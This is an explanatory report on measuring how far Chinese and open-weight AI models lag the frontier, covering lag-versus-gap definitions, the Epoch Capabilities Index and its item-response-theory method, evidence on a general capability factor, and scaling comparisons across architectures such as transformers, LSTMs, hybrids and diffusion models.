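# Do AI developers follow one path, and how can forecasts of fast catch-up be tested?

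## What a common trajectory means and how a lag is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or simulated break-ins to a computer network, on which researchers score AI models to compare them. Every few weeks or months, a developer releases a model that scores higher than all earlier ones. How long will other developers then take to reach the same level, and will their models have the same strengths and weaknesses?

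The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date. A follower is a developer, a country or a class of models whose best model falls short of the frontier. Researchers have mostly measured two followers, Chinese laboratories and open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, whereas users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or the developer's partners. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that the two followers overlap heavily, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading US ones are closed.

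The common-trajectory hypothesis is that AI developers pass through the same capability levels in the same order and differ mainly in when they reach them. A fast-follower forecast is a dated prediction that a follower will soon reach a level the frontier has reached, or will close its lag.

The length of the delay matters to policy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as preparation time for defenders against cyberattacks: those with access to the best closed systems can act before anyone can download an equally strong model. The delay also matters in the dispute over pacing, meaning a deliberate slowdown at the frontier. Donald Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks put the US lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China’s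 AI runs on American chips* quotes and contests this argument. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not build on US progress. If that estimate is right, a US slowdown would also slow China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that export controls on chips, together with obstacles to distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs), could extend a lag of three to six months to nine months.

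### Four claims that sound like one

People who describe the rest of the field as "a few months behind" may mean any of four things:

1. Developers acquire capabilities in the same order. Whoever has the harder skill already had the easier one.
2. Developers improve at the same rate. In any given month the follower gains as much as the leader.
3. The lag is constant. The follower reaches every level a fixed number of months after the leader.
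4. The lag is shrinking. The follower's delay is shorter at each new level than it was at the level before.

Developers can reach the same capabilities in the same order with any lag between them, including one that grows every year. A follower with a constant lag improves at the same rate as the leader only if progress is linear. If the frontier is speeding up, that follower moves at the frontier's earlier, slower pace, so it gains less each month than the leader does.

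A single overall score cannot test whether developers gain abilities in the same order. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for instance, uses a statistical method from educational testing to combine many benchmarks into one number per model. As developers' scores rise, they pass through the same values in the same order, even if their models gain abilities in different orders. A test needs at least two abilities, measured separately in the same models.

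### The pure-lag model

The simplest version of the common-trajectory hypothesis fits in one equation:

C_follower(t) = C_frontier(t − L)

Here C is capability, t is the date and L is the lag in months. With L = 6, the follower's best model in July is as capable as the frontier was the previous January. In the weak reading, C is one overall score. In the strong reading, C is a list of abilities that all have the same lag, so the follower's model is in effect an old frontier model released late.

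A follower whose score rises at a different rate from the leader's would contradict the common-trajectory model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to individual laboratories and found gains of 25 ECI points a year for the US developer Anthropic, 16.2 for the Chinese developer Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for the Chinese start-up Moonshot. These differences are large but rest on few releases. Anthropic's figure falls to 18.1 without Mythos Preview, a model whose ECI score scaling01 had to estimate. Whether the fitted Chinese and US lines meet also depends on the scale. They never meet on the ECI, but they cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score weighted towards coding and tasks that models carry out on their own.

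A different profile of strengths would count against the strong reading. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks and on long simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model four months older. In the long attacks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A delayed copy of the frontier would have matched models from the same date on both. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, so the difference is only suggestive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists lags that vary by domain, with four months on the overall index, six to seven months on cyber capabilities and about seven on reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. But those figures date from May, October and September 2026 respectively,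 so some of the variation may come from the different dates rather than the domains.

The pure-lag model also fails if the follower takes the lead, because L would then have to be negative. This has not happened between countries on the ECI, where every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. It happens often between companies. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google took first place from OpenAI on 19 February and OpenAI retook it on 5 March, each time by about one point, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Chinese models have also led narrower rankings. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews.com, reports that GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding, which is programming work that a model carries out over many steps by itself. The pure-lag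 model therefore describes China and the US on a broad index better than it describes rival US laboratories or any one skill.

### Lag in months, gap in points

Published analyses use "gap" for two different quantities. Strictly, the gap is the difference in score between a follower and the frontier, and the lag is the difference in time.

In a hypothetical example, the frontier score is 100 points in January and rises 2 points a month, reaching 112 in July. The follower's best model scores 100 in July. On a graph of score against date, the gap is 12 points, the vertical distance between the two in July. The lag is six months, the horizontal distance from the follower's July point back to the frontier's line, which was at 100 in January.

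In this example the gap equals the slope times the lag, 2 × 6 = 12. That holds only because the trend is straight. For a pure-lag follower in general,

gap(t) = C_frontier(t) − C_frontier(t − L),

which is whatever the frontier gained during the last L months. Suppose the frontier doubles its pace in July, to 4 points a month. By the next January it stands at 136. The follower, still exactly six months late, has reached 112. The gap has doubled to 24 points and the lag has not moved.

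The lag and the gap can move in opposite directions. The lag shrinks whenever the follower passes through a level faster than the frontier did, however fast the frontier is moving by then. If the invented follower climbs 3 points a month from July, over a stretch that the frontier covered at 2 points a month, it reaches 112 in November, four months after the frontier did. The lag has fallen from six months to four. But the frontier has reached 128 by then, so the gap has risen from 12 points to 16. Commentators could therefore correctly report either that the follower is catching up or that it is falling further behind, depending on which measure they use.

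Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. The ChinaTechNews.com article cites Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, for a shortfall of Chinese models of 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That same month, Epoch AI published its lag of six to seven months for open-weight models on cyber capabilities. These reports are compatible because they concern different tests, and 3 percent of a score could be one month of progress or ten, depending on how fast the best models' scores were rising on that test. A percentage also depends on where zero is on the scale. An 8-point difference between models near 158 on the ECI is about 5 percent. Adding 100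 to every score would reduce that to about 3 percent without changing anything about the models.

### Looking back and looking forward

The six months in the July example is a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the frontier first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current level of 112 points. Nobody can measure this lag in July. The follower will need six months if it gains 2 points a month, four months if it gains 3, and a year if it gains 1.

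Under the pure-lag model the two lags are equal, so people who treat one as the other are assuming that model, usually without noticing. 80,000 Hours does this when it reports that Chinese models score about as well as US models did six and a half months ago, then advises people to expect whatever worries them about today's most powerful US systems to come from China about six months later. The advice may turn out to be right, but it does not follow from the measurement alone. AISI is more careful. It found open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, but warned that this does not predict whether they will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

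A backward-looking lag calls for caution because it does not reflect anything the frontier has done since it passed the follower's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, at 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Its release that same month widened the gap to 9 points, but the lag would have been 3.4 months even without it.

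For Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 calculated the lag in both directions on the ECI. The backward-looking lag was about five months. For the forward-looking lag, the fitted Chinese trend reaches the estimated level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model, with a 90 percent band from just under nine months to just over fourteen. The band is, if anything, too narrow, because it was calculated with Mythos Preview's score fixed at 161, although the estimate ranged from 158 to 166. Even so, five and eleven months are far apart, and a pure-lag follower would show the same lag in both directions. The forward-looking lag can't be measured until a Chinese model reaches that level, and statisticians call such an observation censored.

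### Releases come in steps

The invented frontier moved along a smooth line, but real developers release models weeks or months apart. A follower's score almost never exactly matches that of an earlier frontier model, so anyone measuring a lag has to choose what to compare the follower's score with.

Suppose the frontier consists of two releases, one at 100 points in January and one at 112 in July, and a follower releases a model at 103 points in October. The follower's lag is three months if measured from the next frontier model above it and nine months if measured from the next one below. Interpolation draws a straight line between the two frontier releases. A score of 103 lies a quarter of the way up that line, which corresponds to the middle of February, so the lag is seven and a half months.

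The next-above rule is common and gives the shortest lag. In yaroslavvb's formula the lag is D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. This assumes that the follower kept up with the frontier until T. The next-below rule gives the longest lag, because it counts only a level that the follower has certainly passed. The true lag should lie between the two if frontier developers were making unreleased progress between releases. The two results differ by the time between two frontier releases, which can be half a year, as in the example, or very little. For Kimi K3 on the ECI, scaling01 got 4.37 months with the next-above rule, 5.29 with the next-below rule and 5.27 by interpolation.

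The remaining option is to fit a trend line to each side's releases and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which for Kimi K3 gave 6.08 months. scaling01 prefers this method because it is symmetric and can show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. However, the result depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and the trend line is slow to reflect a follower's real break from its old trend. Trend lines are suited to judging where a country or a class of models is going, while a bracket from the models above and below is suited to judging where one model stands today.

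Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI also counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of repeated re-estimates. With this rule, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026; requiring a strictly higher score would have made it six. The average gap over the same months was 8 points, which Epoch AI likens to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, 8 points would represent about eight months of frontier progress, twice the measured lag. The lenient rule for ties explains a good part of the difference. Some of the rest is probably because the method in effect counts from the next frontier model above the open one.

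The measured lag also depends on which days are counted. A follower that is six months behind on the day of its release is ten months behind four months later if it has released nothing new. Its lag is therefore six months if only release days count, but eight if averaged over all days. Epoch AI counts every day in its comparison of China and the US, which shows a mean lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The lag reached that maximum in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. A range that wide is evidence against a constant lag, but weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfectly regular follower's lag would climb between releases and drop at each one.

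All these methods date models from their public release, but laboratories have them earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. These delays distort the measured lag only if one side waits longer than the other. ChinaTalk argues that US laboratories do wait longer, because they often hold their strongest models back for months while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out, and it adds two months to the US lead to account for this. The two months are a personal estimate, and outsiders have few internal dates to check it against.

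## The Epoch Capabilities Index: can one number rank every model?

Measuring how far behind a developer is "overall" requires one scale that can rank every model. If coding and mathematics were separate abilities that improved at different speeds, a follower would have a separate lag in each, and its overall lag would depend on how the analyst averaged the two lags.

A single benchmark cannot rank every model, because each one covers a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was much better. The later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI uses its method to calculate the ECI. Google DeepMind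 funded the paper, and two of its five authors worked there.

### Item response theory

The method borrows from item response theory (IRT), which can compare pupils who answered different questions. PIRLS, an international study of children's reading, gives each pupil only part of its question pool and uses IRT to put their achievement on a common scale. A percentage of correct answers mixes up how able the pupil is and how hard the questions were. IRT separates the two as follows:

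1. Give every pupil an unknown ability, θ, and every question an unknown difficulty, b, on the same scale.
2. Assume that the chance of a correct answer depends on the distance between them: P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)). Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. The slope, a, sets how sharply the question separates weaker pupils from stronger ones.
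3. Search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the answers the pupils gave.

In the last step, the estimates of difficulty and ability depend on each other, since a question's difficulty depends on who got it wrong and a pupil's ability depends on which questions they got right. The step still works because the pupils' questions overlap. If the formula fits exactly, a pupil's estimated ability should be the same whichever questions they took. The manual of the statistics program Stata calls this invariance. If some questions test a different ability from the rest, the formula does not fit exactly, and the estimate depends on which questions the pupil took.

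### From exam questions to benchmarks

Ho and colleagues put AI models in the place of pupils and whole benchmarks in the place of questions:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. For example, two invented benchmarks might both have a difficulty of 142 on the ECI's scale. On one with a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 has an expected score of σ(0.2 × (150 − 142)) = σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent.

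| Capability of the model | Expected score with slope 0.2 | Expected score with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 8% | under 1% |
| 142 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 83% | 98% |
| 160 | 97% | over 99% |

The steeper benchmark is better at telling apart models close to 142, but it hardly distinguishes a model at 150 from one at 160. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the slope to how much the questions vary in difficulty. A thousand equally hard questions measure precisely around one level of capability and almost nothing elsewhere. If their difficulty varies, they cover a wide range, but less precisely.

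In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78 percent on competition-style mathematics problems and 19 percent on FrontierMath. Under the formula, the competition problems therefore have a difficulty below 142, and FrontierMath has a difficulty above 142.

The formula can also compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A took only an easy benchmark and model B only a hard one, and both scored 50 percent. Model C took both and scored 73 percent on the easy one and 27 percent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, C's capability is one unit above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and one unit below that of the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder, and B is two units more capable than A.

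This comparison can be wrong if model C is unusually good at the tasks in the hard benchmark, because that benchmark will then look easier than it is and B will look weaker. When many models serve as C, such errors tend to cancel out. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They required at least four scores per model, as Epoch AI still does. The comparisons are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these.

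The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, which is between 13 and 16 points on the public scale, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used for the conversion. Epoch AI re-estimates all models and benchmarks together when new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

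### How much does one dimension explain?

How closely the formula matches AI models' actual scores shows how well one number describes them. On average, it explains 81 percent of the differences between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. Models also tend to rank in a similar order on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

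Principal component analysis can check this without assuming a single dimension. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which models differ most, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It also calculates the share of the total variance that each of these components explains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied it to the data behind the ECI, keeping benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance, and its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so it looks like general capability. The second was barely larger than what random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise. The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the first component look somewhat stronger than it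 is.

The idea is older than the ECI. In a 2024 paper on observational scaling laws, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed that a few components explain much of the variance in benchmark scores. They also proposed that, within a family of models, these components rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In the same year, Ilić and Gignac found that one general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

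Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much higher share, 90 percent, for 19 models on five benchmarks. He notes that the equivalent figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40 to 60 percent. These figures don't show that AI models are more one-dimensional than people, because the share depends heavily on which tests and test-takers are analyzed. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover only knowledge, science, mathematics and short programming tasks. Epoch AI's larger set also includes understanding videos and building factories in a computer game, which leaves more room for models to differ. The *ADELE technical blog* objects to this line of research on similar grounds, noting that one study of language models found three factors and another found one.

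### Taking out the date

A more serious problem is that progress over time can inflate all of these shares. Suppose skill in coding contributes nothing to skill in mathematics, or the reverse, but every developer improves at both each year. In a table of models from 2023 to 2026, the early models would be bad at both and the late models good at both, so one component would explain nearly all the variation. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

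Krakauer tested how much of the common dimension is due to date. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Date alone explained 47 to 72 percent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After this adjustment, the first component still explained 77 percent of the remaining variance, down from 90 percent before, and all ten pairwise correlations between benchmarks were still positive. So a model that is better at mathematics than expected for its date tends to be better at programming too. This is the best evidence that the general dimension is more than a time trend, though it comes from only 19 models, and a straight line cannot remove the effect of changes in the pace of progress.

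Krakauer also compared models released in the same period, this time on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the following six months, and 64 percent among four from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This decline would be expected if developers had begun to specialise, but Krakauer says the last group is too small to confirm a second factor. With only four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and replacing one model could change the result completely.

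Krakauer's other argument for hidden specialisation is weaker than it looks. When he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. That alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, even if no model is specialised. The pattern of correlations is more informative than the average. Hard mathematics and graduate-level science questions were still positively correlated, and so were primary-school word problems and short programming tasks. This suggests that difficult reasoning and routine execution are partly separate strengths.

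### Taking out the size

Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size, since developers sell small, cheap models alongside large ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, to build a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, and the dominant factor disappeared. His capability estimates also predicted scores on new tasks better than Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's method did.

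Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and linked about 40 percent of the variance in scores to model size. They compared six possible structures for the abilities behind six benchmarks, and chose one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. They also tested how well each structure predicts answers it has not been fitted to, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Their preferred structure got 0.95, and a general ability alone got 0.90. Six unrelated abilities also got 0.95, but reproduced the correlations between answers less well than any other structure. The general ability is therefore useful but incomplete. Many of the 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models, so this is only indirect evidence about rival developers at the frontier.

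If the common dimension largely reflects model size and the compute behind it, a follower with few chips would fall behind on everything at once. One dimension would also be less useful for comparing the flagship models of a given month, which probably differ less in size than the models on an open leaderboard. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, or five to six ECI points, and differences in specialisation can easily be larger than that.

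### Equal scores, opposite strengths

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two models are tested on a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, each with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Best-fitting index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 147 |
| Model B | 40% | 80% | 147 |

At 147, the formula predicts 60 percent on both benchmarks. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, but no other index score fits either model better. Model A would have an index score of 152 based on coding alone and 143 based on mathematics alone. At a frontier pace of 13 to 16 points a year, that nine-point gap equals about seven or eight months of progress. If A belonged to a follower, the follower would be that many months further behind in mathematics than in coding, and the index would not show the difference.

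Real models differ in this way too, though usually by less. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's second component captures a similar difference. A model scores higher on it for doing well at tasks it carries out by itself over many steps, and lower for doing well at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

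The Epoch AI essay describes two possible worlds that could explain why a single dimension explains so much. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it gets better at everything. In the "contingent" world, many independent abilities each take separate work, and developers improve all of them because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Removing the effect of date does not distinguish them either, because a developer with more money could be above average for the date in every skill it paid for.

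Fast-follower forecasts are safer in the deep world, where a follower that catches up in general ability catches up nearly everywhere, including on tasks that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it catches up only where it has invested, so its scores on popular benchmarks do not predict much else. The essay treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and did not also get outstanding mathematics. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the general dimension, that would support the deep world. Such a test is hard to design because outsiders do not know what developers have trained on.

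Because models are stronger in some fields than others, Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber capabilities, on the same scale as the general one. A model can then score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Each separate index requires only two benchmarks in its field, so these scores often rest on very few results.

### Can developers inflate their scores?

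Some of the scores in the ECI come from developers, who can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI replies that it also runs benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer.

Developers can also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that at least one leading laboratory had reported in its own publications with benchmarks that none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to two to three months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences at least as large, so this one could be chance. But the test averaged over all models, and the measured lag between two groups of models is distorted only if one group's scores are inflated more than the other's.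 Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### An index with weights chosen by hand

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index avoids most of this statistical modeling. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories that count for 25 percent each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis runs the evaluations itself, so comparing two models requires no assumptions about how difficult one test is relative to another.

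The weights in this index can be criticised as arbitrary. A follower that is strong in coding would move up if coding counted for half of the total. The choice of weights may partly explain why scaling01's trend lines for China and the US cross on this index but never meet on the ECI. However, the weights are public, so anyone who disagrees with them can calculate a different average. The ECI also depends on human choices. Epoch AI decides which benchmarks to include, and since the method treats each benchmark as a single unit, splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

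An average can also hide a profile as uneven as those of the two invented models. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Its total of 26.0 combines 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. Like Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis publishes more specialised scores. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for professions such as law, finance and healthcare.

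Version changes are a bigger problem for measuring lags than the index's weights. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 7 June, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and two Chinese open-weight models, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 54.7 and 51.5. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described on 16 June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and both Chinese models scored 44. In nine days, the gap between MiniMax M3 and Claude Opus 4.8 had grown from about 7 points to 12, and MiniMax M3 had lost its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro. The copy may have used different settings for some models, but the most likely cause is the change of tests. Both scores used to calculate a lag need to come from the same version, and a trend line that runs across versions mixes progress in AI with changes in the test.

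### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. Without such units, he argues, one can't say that progress is speeding up or that one model was a bigger leap than another. This objection applies to both indexes. Epoch AI maintains that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Some support comes from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. When the ECI was launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of that length. But this shows only that the two scales agree, and Lewis's objection applies to METR's scale too.

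If Lewis is right, gaps in points, comparisons of slopes, and lags calculated from interpolation or trend lines are all unreliable, because they depend on distances along the scale. A lag calculated with the next-above or next-below rule depends only on the order of the models, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which two frontier releases the follower's level falls between.

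## Architectures: do different designs improve along the same curve?

The ECI puts models built in different ways on one scale, but it can't show whether one design would improve more than another if both got ten times more computation. A neural network's architecture is the plan for what its layers calculate and how they pass information on. Nearly all leading language models use some form of the transformer, an architecture from 2017. Its central operation, attention, compares each word directly with the words before it. If adding computation improves all workable architectures at the same rate, a developer using an unusual one may reach a given capability earlier or later than its rivals, but it still follows the same path.

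### A shift or a new exponent

Researchers usually compare architectures by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A scaling curve shows the lowest loss a design can reach with a given amount of training compute. It roughly follows a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^−γ

C is compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. E is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute can lower, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets how high the curve lies above the floor, and the exponent γ sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows.

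A new design can shift the curve by lowering A and leaving γ unchanged. It then needs a fixed fraction of the old compute, say half, to reach any given loss. If a design has a higher γ, its compute advantage grows with scale. With a γ 10 percent higher, the advantage grows by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute.

Both kinds of advantage can be expressed as a time lag. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Suppose two developers keep to that pace, but one uses a design that needs twice the compute for the same performance. That developer stays about six months behind, as in the pure-lag model. If its design instead has the lower exponent from the example above, its lag grows by about a month every year.

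### From recurrent networks to transformers

Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary of fixed size. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory). Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers had a better exponent than LSTMs as the number of parameters grew, because transformers made better use of long texts. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a rare case of a new exponent.

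Gundlach and colleagues repeated the comparison with compute. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate for both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Extending the fitted lines to the compute levels of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. They then removed four later improvements from their transformer, such as newer ways of encoding word order, and the slope barely changed. This suggests that the move to transformers changed the exponent, while the later refinements shifted the curve with little change to its slope.

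However, the models in this experiment were tiny, and the largest ratios are extrapolations. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the difference.

Recurrent designs may be able to scale as well as transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, in 672 training runs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, over almost five orders of magnitude. The compute needed for attention grows faster than the length of the text, so an xLSTM can have more parameters for the same compute. The best models of both designs at each budget fell close to a single line relating size to loss. Beck and colleagues developed the xLSTM, so an independent replication would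 be valuable.

### Mixtures, hybrids and diffusion

A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. One of their mixtures, which used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, matched a standard model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, with less than a seventh of the compute. The advantage grew with compute, which would mean that the design changes the exponent of the scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues instead treat the advantage as a constant factor of two, based on earlier literature. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026)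 also describes theoretical conditions under which extra experts mainly shift the curve rather than change its exponent. Only measurements at several scales can show whether the efficiency gain that Moonshot claims for Kimi K3 is constant or grows with compute.

Hybrids replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which need less computation. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The team trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured it after five amounts of text. They called the exponents "statistically indistinguishable", which is weaker than showing they are equal. The estimated exponent for parameters was 0.252 for the transformer, 0.226 for the hybrid and 0.183 for the recurrent network, with wide margins of error. When the team assumed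 equal exponents, the hybrid did clearly better in the term for training data, which shifts the curve without changing its exponents. They project that a transformer of 1 billion parameters needs 1.3 times as much text to match a hybrid of the same size, rising to 1.9 times at 70 billion. The 70 billion figure extrapolates well beyond the sizes in the experiment.

Several teams have settled on similar mixtures of linear and full attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) uses four for each full-attention layer in a smaller model and seven in a larger one, and reports that hybrids outperform models with only full attention throughout its fitted curves.

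Diffusion language models differ more from the standard design. A standard, autoregressive model writes one token after another, while a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills in many at once. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models of ten variants for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. Under the older scoring method, diffusion needed 17.8 times as much compute as autoregression to reach the same loss. Scoring the same models in the order in which they fill in the blanks reduced this to 12.8 times. Writing in blocks of four tokens, together with a more efficient network layout, reduced it to 3.0 times. Part of that last improvement comes from making diffusion more like autoregression, since a block diffusion model writes its blocks from left to right.

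The slopes hardly differed, so in practice the curves are shifted versions of each other. The exponent was 0.0618 for autoregressive models and between 0.0623 and 0.0659 for diffusion models, a slight advantage for diffusion. Even if the largest difference is real, the fitted lines for autoregression and full-text diffusion would meet only after nearly 17 further tenfold increases in compute.

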